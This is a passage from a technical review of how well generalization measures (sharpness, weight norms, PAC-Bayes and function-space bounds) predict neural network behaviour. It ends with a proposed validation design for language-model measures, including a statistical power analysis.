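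The researchers also tested seven rules of thumb, such as "more dropout means a smaller gap", each on networks that differed only in the relevant setting. The dropout rule had a tau of 0.97, compared with 0.15 for the best sharpness measure. The average across all seven rules was 0.59, compared with 0.52 for sharpness. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sharpness measure, because the rules are based on years of experience with test results and the measure doesn't use such results. Still, it shows that a coefficient of 0.52 is less impressive than it sounds when someone already knows how each network was trained.

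### The average and the worst case

If there are no ties, an averaged coefficient of 0.52 means the measure ranks about 76 percent of pairs correctly. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that the other 24 percent matter more. A theory of generalization should hold in every setting it is supposed to cover, and an average can hide a setting in which the theory always fails.

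In this study, an environment is a pair of configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as two networks that are identical except that one has three layers and the other has four. Training each configuration ten times with different random seeds gave 100 comparisons per environment. A measure's sign-error is the share of comparisons in which it changes in the opposite direction to the generalization gap. Random guessing would have a sign-error of 0.5. A measure's robust sign-error is its highest sign-error in any environment.

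Across 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, the worst possible score. This means that each measure was wrong for every pair of seeds in at least one environment. Since all the measures got the same score, it can't be used to choose between them, and with enough environments almost any measure will probably fail somewhere. Dziugaite and colleagues treat this result as a starting point. They also report how each measure does in 90 percent of the environments and look for the settings in which the failures occur.

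Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some norm-based measures rose as the generalization gap fell, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. The effect of depth was harder to predict. One flatness measure did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five, and almost all of its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10 networks. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed, so a family that looks poor on average can still be the best choice for one kind of comparison.

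Making these networks wider hardly changed their generalization gaps, so many apparent differences between widths were sampling noise. Dziugaite and colleagues removed the environments in which noise dominated, which left only 328 of 4,000. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their comparisons this way, so some of their lower coefficients may reflect noise in the gaps as well as failures of the measures.

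The two studies also disagree about depth. Jiang and colleagues found a tau of 0.82 for the best sharpness measure among networks that differed only in depth. Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than chance on average in their depth comparisons on CIFAR-10. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout and none in the later one did, which may partly explain the disagreement. If so, a measure's success can depend on settings other than the one being compared.

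### Why a norm can predict without being a cause

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why they don't require a measure to succeed in every conceivable setting. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight vector and decides between two classes by the sign of the result. Multiplying the weights by 10 makes their norm ten times as large but leaves every decision the same, so the norm has no effect on the error rate.

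A support vector machine chooses the weight vector with the smallest norm among those that classify every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. A small norm then means that the two classes lie far apart, which is a good reason to expect few errors. Among classifiers trained this way, the norm can be an excellent predictor of errors, but it stops working if someone rescales the weights after training. A measure can thus be useful for models from one training method and useless for others, so anyone testing it has to state which models the test covers.

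### The fragility audit

Small changes to the training procedure often have little effect on a network's test error. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* that a measure of generalization should not change much in these cases either, and they call a measure fragile if it does.

Their main example is the path norm, one of the better norm-based measures in the earlier test. To compute it, we multiply the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, add up these products over all paths and take the square root. Rescaling one layer and compensating in the next doesn't change the path norm. For instance, the two versions of the toy network with weights u and v both have a path norm of 1.

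Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent and small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000. Switching to the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate reduced it to about 0.1, and lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The test error was similar in all three cases. As they gave more of the training images wrong labels, the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another.

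The path norm can also keep changing after the network has stopped improving. Once the network classified all its training images correctly, the path norm kept rising with Adam but slowly declined with stochastic gradient descent. For networks whose layers normalize their inputs, Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable schedule of growing learning rates makes the weights larger and larger while keeping the function at every step the same as under an ordinary schedule. In their experiment, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

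The measures were compared on pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most 1 percentage point. The table gives the typical factor by which each measure differs between the two networks in a pair.

| Measure | Typical factor between networks with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes measure scaled to the size of each weight | 1.1 |
| Original PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
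| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretching factors | about 10²⁸ |

The path norm typically changes by a far smaller factor than the million-fold change in the main example, which was evidently an extreme case. The score also depends on how a measure is written. Taking the square root of a measure turns a factor of 100 into 10 without changing the ranking of the networks, and a product over 50 layers naturally varies more than a sum. It would be more informative to compare the variation among equally good networks with the variation between good and bad ones. A stable measure can also be a poor predictor. The number of parameters has a perfect score because it does not depend on training, yet it predicted the gap badly.

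One objection is that the choice of optimizer can change what a network learns, and a good measure should detect this. Zhang and Louis agree, and ask only that a measure stay stable when the network's predictions do. Even this requirement is too strict for a measure meant to predict how a network responds to fine-tuning, because the two versions of the toy network make identical predictions but respond differently when fine-tuned.

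### A measure that misses the difficulty of the data

The original PAC-Bayes measure is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it has another weakness. Apart from constants, it is

√((‖w‖²/4σ² + log n) / n)

where ‖w‖ is the size of the weights, n is the number of training examples and σ is the amount of random noise the weights can take before the training error becomes too high. Zhang and Louis computed it for the same network trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed widely and fell at different rates as the training sets grew, yet the measure was nearly the same for all three collections.

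Compression bounds have a related problem. Lotfi and colleagues obtained very tight ones for image classifiers in 2022, two years before their bounds for language models. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed model's training error was large and close to its test error, so training error accounted for most of the bound. The description length hardly changed with the size of the training set or when they switched from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits.

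A valid bound may be tight for this reason and still be a guarantee about the compressed model. But it explains little about why the original network, which makes almost no errors on its training data, does well on new images. Much of the information about how well the model generalizes comes from the observed error, and little comes from the complexity term.

### The function-space bound

The bound that did best in the audit doesn't use the trained weights at all. It starts from the probability P that a network with randomly chosen weights would classify every training example correctly. If P is relatively large, the architecture has a natural tendency towards functions that fit these data. With n training examples, the bound on the error rate ε is

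−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are the accepted probabilities of failure from the draw of the data and from the draw of the function. Suppose that n is 10,000, P is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and δ and γ are both 1 percent. The right-hand side is then about 0.102, so the error rate is below 9.7 percent. A probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ seems hopelessly small, but it would be e⁻⁶⁹³¹ if all 10,000 labels in a two-class problem were coin flips for the network.

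In the experiments, this bound was close to the test error. It ranked the three image collections correctly and rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Zhang and Louis also rearranged the pixels of handwritten digits. Applying the same rearrangement to every image should not affect a fully connected network, because its structure does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. The bound stayed at 0.142 and the test error at about 0.03. When they rearranged the training and test images independently, the error rose to about 0.5 and the bound to 0.532.

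However, the bound gives the same value for every network with the same architecture and training data, so it can't show whether one optimizer works better than another or distinguish matched-loss models that differ only in how they were trained. Researchers also have to approximate P by treating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out feature learning, the development of new internal representations during training. Finally, the guarantee covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, with each function's chance of being drawn proportional to how likely random weights are to produce it. The trained network may be unlike a typical draw. Zhang and Louis recommend the bound as a reference for testing other measures and see it as a reason to look for measures of functions instead of weights.

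### Sharpness and complexity together

Jiang and colleagues tested two measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights in a single formula, and found that leaving out the size made little difference. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formula was the reason. They keep the two numbers separate and predict that one network will have a smaller generalization gap than another only when it is lower on both. The contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong, which would be about 50 percent if the numbers were unrelated to the gap.

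The researchers combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The contradiction rate depended heavily on how far they moved the weights, evidently because curvature at a single point misses much of what happens further away. For a ResNet-18 without normalization layers, combining curvature at the trained weights with the size of the weights gave a contradiction rate of 49.5 percent. When they instead measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size, the rate fell to 3.4 percent. For a vision transformer, the same change reduced it from 39.8 to 7.0 percent.

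The most reliable measure of complexity was the function norm, the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. It is the same for any two sets of weights that compute the same function. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks with different architectures, optimizers or training data, the function norm combined with noise-based sharpness had contradiction rates of 2.1 to 6.6 percent. The size of the weights had rates of 9.2 to 30.7 percent when combined with the same kind of sharpness, and up to 65.6 percent when combined with curvature.

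These results are much better than those of the earlier studies, but the test is easier in one respect. Cheng and colleagues make no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex, so the rate leaves out the pairs that would require weighing sharpness against complexity. They also define the gap as a difference in loss. Among networks with almost no training loss, those with larger outputs are more confident and have a higher loss on every test image they misclassify. The function norm may therefore predict the gap partly because it measures confidence, without showing which network makes fewer mistakes.

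One architecture, a WideResNet without normalization layers, remained unexplained, as no combination had a contradiction rate below 27.7 percent for it. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or whether a third factor is missing.

### Corrupted images

The tests described above all used new images from the training distribution. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them instead on corrupted and perturbed versions of its test images. Only the image quality changed, while the objects and classes stayed the same.

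Measures that worked well on clean images did not reliably work on other images. Sharpness measures were the most consistent. Calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy, were somewhat more useful on corrupted images, but only for one architecture. Their averaged coefficient was 0.355 for that architecture and below 0.1 for the other two. Results also depended on which training setting varied. Many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but more of them worked when weight decay varied.

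Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose a network, which is closer to how a developer might use the measure. They computed the regret, which is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap on the altered images and 1 if it has the largest. For example, if the gaps range from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 23, the regret is 0.15.

| Basis for the choice | Average regret |
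|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.132 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to changes in the image | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 |
| Training loss | 0.195 |
| Calibration error | 0.206 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 |

Sharpness was only slightly better than validation accuracy. The averages cover 26 sets of networks, and the 95 percent intervals overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 for sharpness, 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy). Inaccurate networks can also score well on the target if their gap is small. A network with 70 percent accuracy in training and 60 percent on corrupted images would rank above one with 99 and 80 percent. The researchers limited this problem by considering only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a threshold they did not fix in advance.

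### Lessons for language models

The problem with the depth-only measure also arises with language models, where size can play the same role as depth, as it did in O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of flatness across base models. The obvious remedy is to compare models that differ in only one respect, as Jiang and colleagues did. Sampling noise is just as serious a problem, because the differences between matched-loss models may be small and an unfiltered ranking could be largely due to chance. The case for reporting failures separately also applies to language models, since Wen and colleagues found that checkpoints that do well on one set of film reviews may do badly on another.

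Nakai and colleagues used validation accuracy as a baseline, and sharpness barely improved on it for corrupted images. The equivalent baseline for language models is held-out loss, and a measure of their generalization has to improve on it.

The fragility audit needs more adaptation for language models. Equal test error is a reasonable sign that two image classifiers generalize equally well, but two language models with equal loss can behave very differently on rare prompts. A measure that differs between them may therefore be fragile, or it may reflect the difference we want to measure. The audit would have to compare models that match in the behaviour the measure is meant to predict.

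Other parts of the method depend on classification. Jiang and colleagues could train every network to the same tiny loss and still find a wide range of generalization gaps. Language models don't reach such a low loss on their pretraining text, and their gaps are usually so small that there is little to predict. The function-space bound requires a model that gets every training example right, which makes no sense for text, where many different words can follow the same context.

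There is also little reason to expect the same measures to work best for large language models. Except for Cheng and colleagues' vision transformers, the networks in these studies were convolutional or fully connected. Even among small convolutional networks, sharpness successfully predicted the effect of depth in one collection but not in another.

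## How a measure for language models could be validated

A new measure has to improve on held-out loss. Models with the same loss tend to get similar task scores, so developers fit a curve, called a downstream scaling law, that relates loss to the score on a task, and use it to forecast larger models' scores.

### How well loss predicts task scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. The usual simple curve fitted closely on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to show a clear trend, or fell as the loss improved.

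Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. In one collection of models, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed unrelated to loss, but only because the models' losses were so similar. A trend appeared in another collection with a wider range of losses. The text used to measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another web-based corpus, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code, the C4 models seemed much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss.

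*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the curve with a small neural network. The network takes a model's scores during the first fifth of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of a validation text, and predicts the later scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve based on average loss, even though the curve was given the true later loss. The table shows average errors in percentage points on four tasks.

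| Task | Always predicting the average score | Curve based on loss | Network, earlier scores only | Network, earlier scores and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.59 | 4.01 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.87 | 4.96 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| MMLU | 3.87 | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| BoolQ | 7.03 | 6.47 | 5.69 | 5.28 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, the curve was barely better than always predicting the average score. About 90 percent of the network's overall advantage came from using a flexible model that takes the run's earlier scores as input. So if researchers have already run the test of interest on earlier checkpoints, those scores are a stronger baseline than loss.

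The token probabilities account for the other 10 percent, and averaging them removed the benefit. An average hides how the losses are distributed. For example, a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each has the same average loss as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.278. Recording the individual losses takes almost no computation, so a measure that takes a lot of it should have to outperform them too.

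### Correlating what in-domain performance does not explain

A model that does well on familiar data usually does better on unfamiliar data as well. Two OOD scores can therefore be correlated just because both depend on in-domain performance. Boglioni and colleagues removed this common influence by computing partial correlations, in four steps:

1. At several checkpoints of a fine-tuning run, record the accuracy on the in-domain test and on each OOD test.
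2. For each OOD test, fit a smooth curve that predicts its accuracy from the in-domain accuracy.
3. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint. The difference is the residual.
4. Correlate the residuals of one OOD test with those of another.

Invented accuracies for two OOD tests, A and B, show what difference this makes:

| In-domain accuracy | A: predicted | A: actual | A: residual | B: predicted | B: actual | B: residual |
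|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 62 | +2 | 55 | 54 | −1 |
| 80 | 66 | 65 | −1 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| 85 | 70 | 72 | +2 | 63 | 62 | −1 |
| 90 | 74 | 71 | −3 | 66 | 66 | 0 |

The actual accuracies correlate at 0.80, but the residuals correlate at −0.58, so checkpoints that do better than expected on A tend to do worse than expected on B.

In the real experiment, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2 on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two large datasets of sentence pairs. They then tested the models on seven OOD datasets: the other large dataset, three ordinary ones (SciTail, WNLI and RTE) and three designed to mislead models (PAWS, HANS and ANLI).

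They found no consistent pattern. The sign of a partial correlation could change from one model to another, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. The largest models also generalized unevenly. After training on SNLI, OPT-30B scored 96.1 percent in-domain and OLMo2-32B scored 98.0. OPT was better on SciTail (76.8 against 60.7 percent), but OLMo2 was better on PAWS (69.6 against 49.7).

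These findings cover only one kind of task, and OPT scored close to random guessing on several tests, so its residuals there must be mostly noise. The correlations also come from checkpoints of just three runs per model, so strong ones can arise by chance. The findings are therefore better evidence that one OOD test can't substitute for another than that any two tests conflict.

If OOD results really are this inconsistent, there is a mathematical limit on how well one measure can predict them all. When the residuals on two tests correlate at r, no measure can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. This limit is 0.71 if the residuals are uncorrelated and 0.5 if r is −0.5. For seven tests with uncorrelated residuals, it is 1/√7, or about 0.38. A single measure might still predict one kind of behaviour well, so researchers should say which kind it is meant to predict.

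### Open models for testing measures

Researchers can now test measures on several collections of models with public weights and checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to each of the five smallest sizes of Pythia. Each run has 154 checkpoints and differs from the others of its size only in its random seed, which determines the initial weights and the contents of each batch. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an older set of GPT-2 models with five seeds at each of two sizes.

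The suite released with *DataDecide* (2025) is more varied, with more than 30,000 checkpoints of models trained on 25 corpora. The largest recent suite is Delphi, which Marin's *About Delphi* describes as inspired by Pythia. According to *Meta Models* (2026), Delphi's 88 runs share one training recipe, with three seeds at each of the second- and third-largest compute budgets.

| Suite | Largest model (parameters) | Repeated runs |
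|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 410 million | 10 seeds at each of 5 sizes |
| GPT-2 on OpenWebText | 345 million | 5 seeds at each of 2 sizes |
| DataDecide | 1 billion | 3 seeds for each of 25 corpora and 14 sizes |
| Delphi | 25 billion | 3 seeds at each of 2 budgets |

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) notes that the last released checkpoints of DataDecide's 750-million-parameter models come from about 41 percent of the way through training.

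### How much models from different seeds vary

Retraining a model with a new seed hardly changes its loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs. Behaviour can vary much more. In a small model tested by *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.01 for the loss on C4 but 0.17 for the loss on BoolQ. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reported large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when all the runs used the same data in the same order.

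Average scores can hide such differences. In most PolyPythias runs, accuracy was similar across seeds, but the models often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when their answers are identical. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25 percent, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. Some of the disagreement must come from questions on which small models are guessing.

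Some abilities appear in one training run and not in another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on a task can form two separate groups, because some seeds produce a model that solves the task and others produce one that fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in Pythia models such abilities appear abruptly, when the model learns attention patterns the task requires. These tasks would make good targets for a measure, because the models share a recipe but differ clearly in what they can do.

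Seeds are less certain to provide enough variation in large models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions grew more alike across seeds again late in training, while those of the smallest models did not. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 percent. But disagreement between models shrinks slowly with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it as how much combining the models' predictions lowers the loss, and in their fits it was only 17 to 37 percent lower for models ten times as large.

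van der Wal and colleagues used their suite to test a kind of measure computed from weights. They calculated statistics such as the norm and variance of the weights, used them to sort checkpoints into five states, and counted how often each run was in each state. Among the models with 410 million parameters, the counts explained 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy. However, two of those ten runs had spikes in their training loss and ended up much worse, so anyone watching the loss could have picked them out. Among the models with 160 million parameters, which had no such outliers, the counts explained 3 percent. The high figure thus shows that the measure detects failed runs, which is much easier than distinguishing between successful ones.

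### A six-step validation design

Each step in the following design has a precedent in published protocols, but the combination is a proposal, not an established standard.

**Researchers should state in advance** which behaviour the measure is meant to predict, how they will score it and what would count as success. Otherwise they can try many tests and report only the one that worked. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* fixed four hypotheses and two tolerances in writing before examining any accuracies in its DataDecide analysis. Marin registered a forecast of the largest Delphi model's loss before training it, and the forecast was correct to within 0.2 percent. The test items should be new, since soft contamination can raise scores on published ones.

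Researchers should assemble models whose losses differ by no more than those of repeated runs. If the loss across repeated runs has a standard deviation of 0.008, about 95 percent of pairs differ by less than 0.023, which is a reasonable tolerance for models of the same size. The losses should match on several kinds of text, because models that match on web pages may not match on code. To get enough variation in behaviour, researchers can use different seeds, corpora and optimizers, along with methods such as Nexus, which change task scores while keeping loss nearly equal.

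**Testing what loss does not predict.** Researchers should learn the relation between loss and behaviour from a wider range of models than the matched ones. Loss hardly varies among matched models, so it can't predict much there, and comparing how well loss and the measure correlate with behaviour would unfairly favour even a mediocre measure. Researchers can then adapt the method of Boglioni and colleagues by predicting both the behaviour and the measure from loss, model size and existing benchmark scores, and correlating the two sets of residuals.

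A measure can be tested on behaviours and model families that were held out when it was developed. Hu and colleagues tested their network on new seeds, on an unfamiliar corpus, on Pythia and a partly recurrent model, and on 13 tasks left out of its training. Errors from the loss-based curve were about four times as large on the unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar models. Tests on new seeds alone would not have revealed this weakness.

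Researchers also have to settle every choice within the measure, such as which layer to use, before this test. Wen and colleagues computed seven measures from activations and gradients at each layer of OLMo3 and correlated them with scores on their conflict tests, in which a shallow pattern and the intended task lead to different answers. When they picked the best layer for each dataset, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 by the same procedure.

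A measure and a behaviour can be correlated because something else, such as the corpus, affects both. Researchers should therefore change the measure while keeping the loss the same, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. An intervention rarely changes only one thing, so two different interventions are more convincing than one. For instance, if flatness matters, a higher learning rate and sharpness-aware minimization should both improve the behaviour, and the improvement should depend on how much flatter each makes the model.

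One way to validate a measure is to repeat it under harmless changes. As in the adapted fragility audit described earlier, the measure should vary less among models that behave alike than among models that behave differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated runs of one recipe as a control condition, because they show how much results differ when the recipe stays the same. In its fine-tuning experiments, this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that the same setup could improve training in one run and harm it in another, so a single run might have supported either conclusion.

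### How many models are enough

The number of models determines how large a correlation has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For n independent models, the test statistic is

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 20 models, t must exceed 2.10 to reach the 5 percent level, so r must exceed about 0.44. If researchers try ten useless, independent measures, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by ten, which raises the threshold for r to about 0.60.

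| Independent models | Threshold for one measure | Threshold for ten measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Each quantity that researchers control for reduces the effective sample size by about one model. With 20 models, controlling for loss raises the thresholds slightly, to 0.46 and 0.62.

A small study can also miss a useful measure. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of 20 models has about a 62 percent chance of passing the lower threshold and a 27 percent chance of passing the higher one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this correlation when testing ten measures, researchers need about 47 models.

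Noise in the target makes validation harder still, because it weakens the observed correlation. On a test with 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If half of the variance between models is noise of this kind, a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.42. Models with matched loss may differ by only a few points, so validation needs either a long test or a behaviour on which the models differ sharply.

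### Why neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

A series of 200 checkpoints from one run provides less evidence than 200 separately trained models, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it and so shares nearly all of its training with its neighbours. Many quantities also drift slowly during a run. If flatness and a test score both rise, they will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other.

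Suppose that the measure and the behaviour each have a correlation of 0.95 between one checkpoint and the next, and that this correlation fades steadily over longer gaps. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent observations is

n × (1 − 0.95²) / (1 + 0.95²)

For 200 checkpoints, this is only about 10, so the threshold for one measure is about 0.63 instead of 0.14. The problem is smaller if the behaviour fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, as some of Wen and colleagues' scores do. Even then, all the evidence comes from a single training run, so the result may not hold for another.

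Copies that branch from a shared run have a similar weakness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies separate, the less their predictions disagree. The copies are still useful for testing a deliberate change because they start out identical. But testing six copies of one checkpoint shows only how the change affects that checkpoint, so researchers need other starting points to learn whether the effect is general. When estimating correlations, they should use one checkpoint per run or treat each whole run as a single observation.

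### Applying the design to flatness and conflict tests

Neither flatness nor the conflict tests have passed all six steps. The table summarizes the evidence so far.

| Step | Flatness | Conflict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target in advance | Partly: theory links it to forgetting in fine-tuning | Not yet: the results after fine-tuning come from two checkpoints |
| Matched-loss models | Passed in small masked models; limited evidence in larger ones | Partly: loss was stable, but the checkpoints come from the same runs |
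| Predict what loss does not | Weak evidence for task quality, better for retention | Promising, from one pair of checkpoints |
| Hold out behaviours and families | Not passed: the direction varies | Not passed: scores on different datasets often disagree |
| Change the measure deliberately | Partly: training methods that reduce curvature also reduced forgetting | Partly: chosen data steered one arithmetic test |
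| Repeat under harmless changes | Fails for behaviour on new inputs; little tested for fine-tuning | Passed for rewording, not tested on new training runs |

O'Neill and colleagues found that flatness was a weak predictor of task quality at equal loss but a better predictor of what models retained. The second result comes from only eight models. With a sample that small, a correlation must exceed 0.71 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the observed correlation was −0.71, right at the threshold.

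In the last step, rescaling the weights counts as a harmless change only when the target is behaviour on new inputs, not the response to fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues repeated each conflict test with four randomly selected sets of prompt examples, so the switches are probably not due to an unlucky choice of examples. But this doesn't show whether the switches would also appear in other training runs.

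One of the seven measures that Wen and colleagues computed, the total squared size of the gradients on the test examples, is closely related to flatness. Its correlation with giving the intended answer ranged from about 0.7 to −0.8, depending on the dataset and layer. Flatter checkpoints therefore did better in some cases and worse in others. All of these checkpoints came from OLMo3, so even the strong correlations could be due to drift.

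The 50 final models of PolyPythias would allow a better test of flatness. Researchers could fine-tune all of them in the same way and measure how much each one forgets. If they compare each model only with others of its size, a correlation above about 0.29 would be significant when testing one measure, or above 0.41 when testing ten. These models are probably too small for the conflict tests, since even OLMo3-7B followed the pattern almost every time on some of those tests. Testing whether conflict-test scores predict behaviour after fine-tuning would require many independent runs of models with billions of parameters, but Delphi has only three seeds at each of two large budgets.
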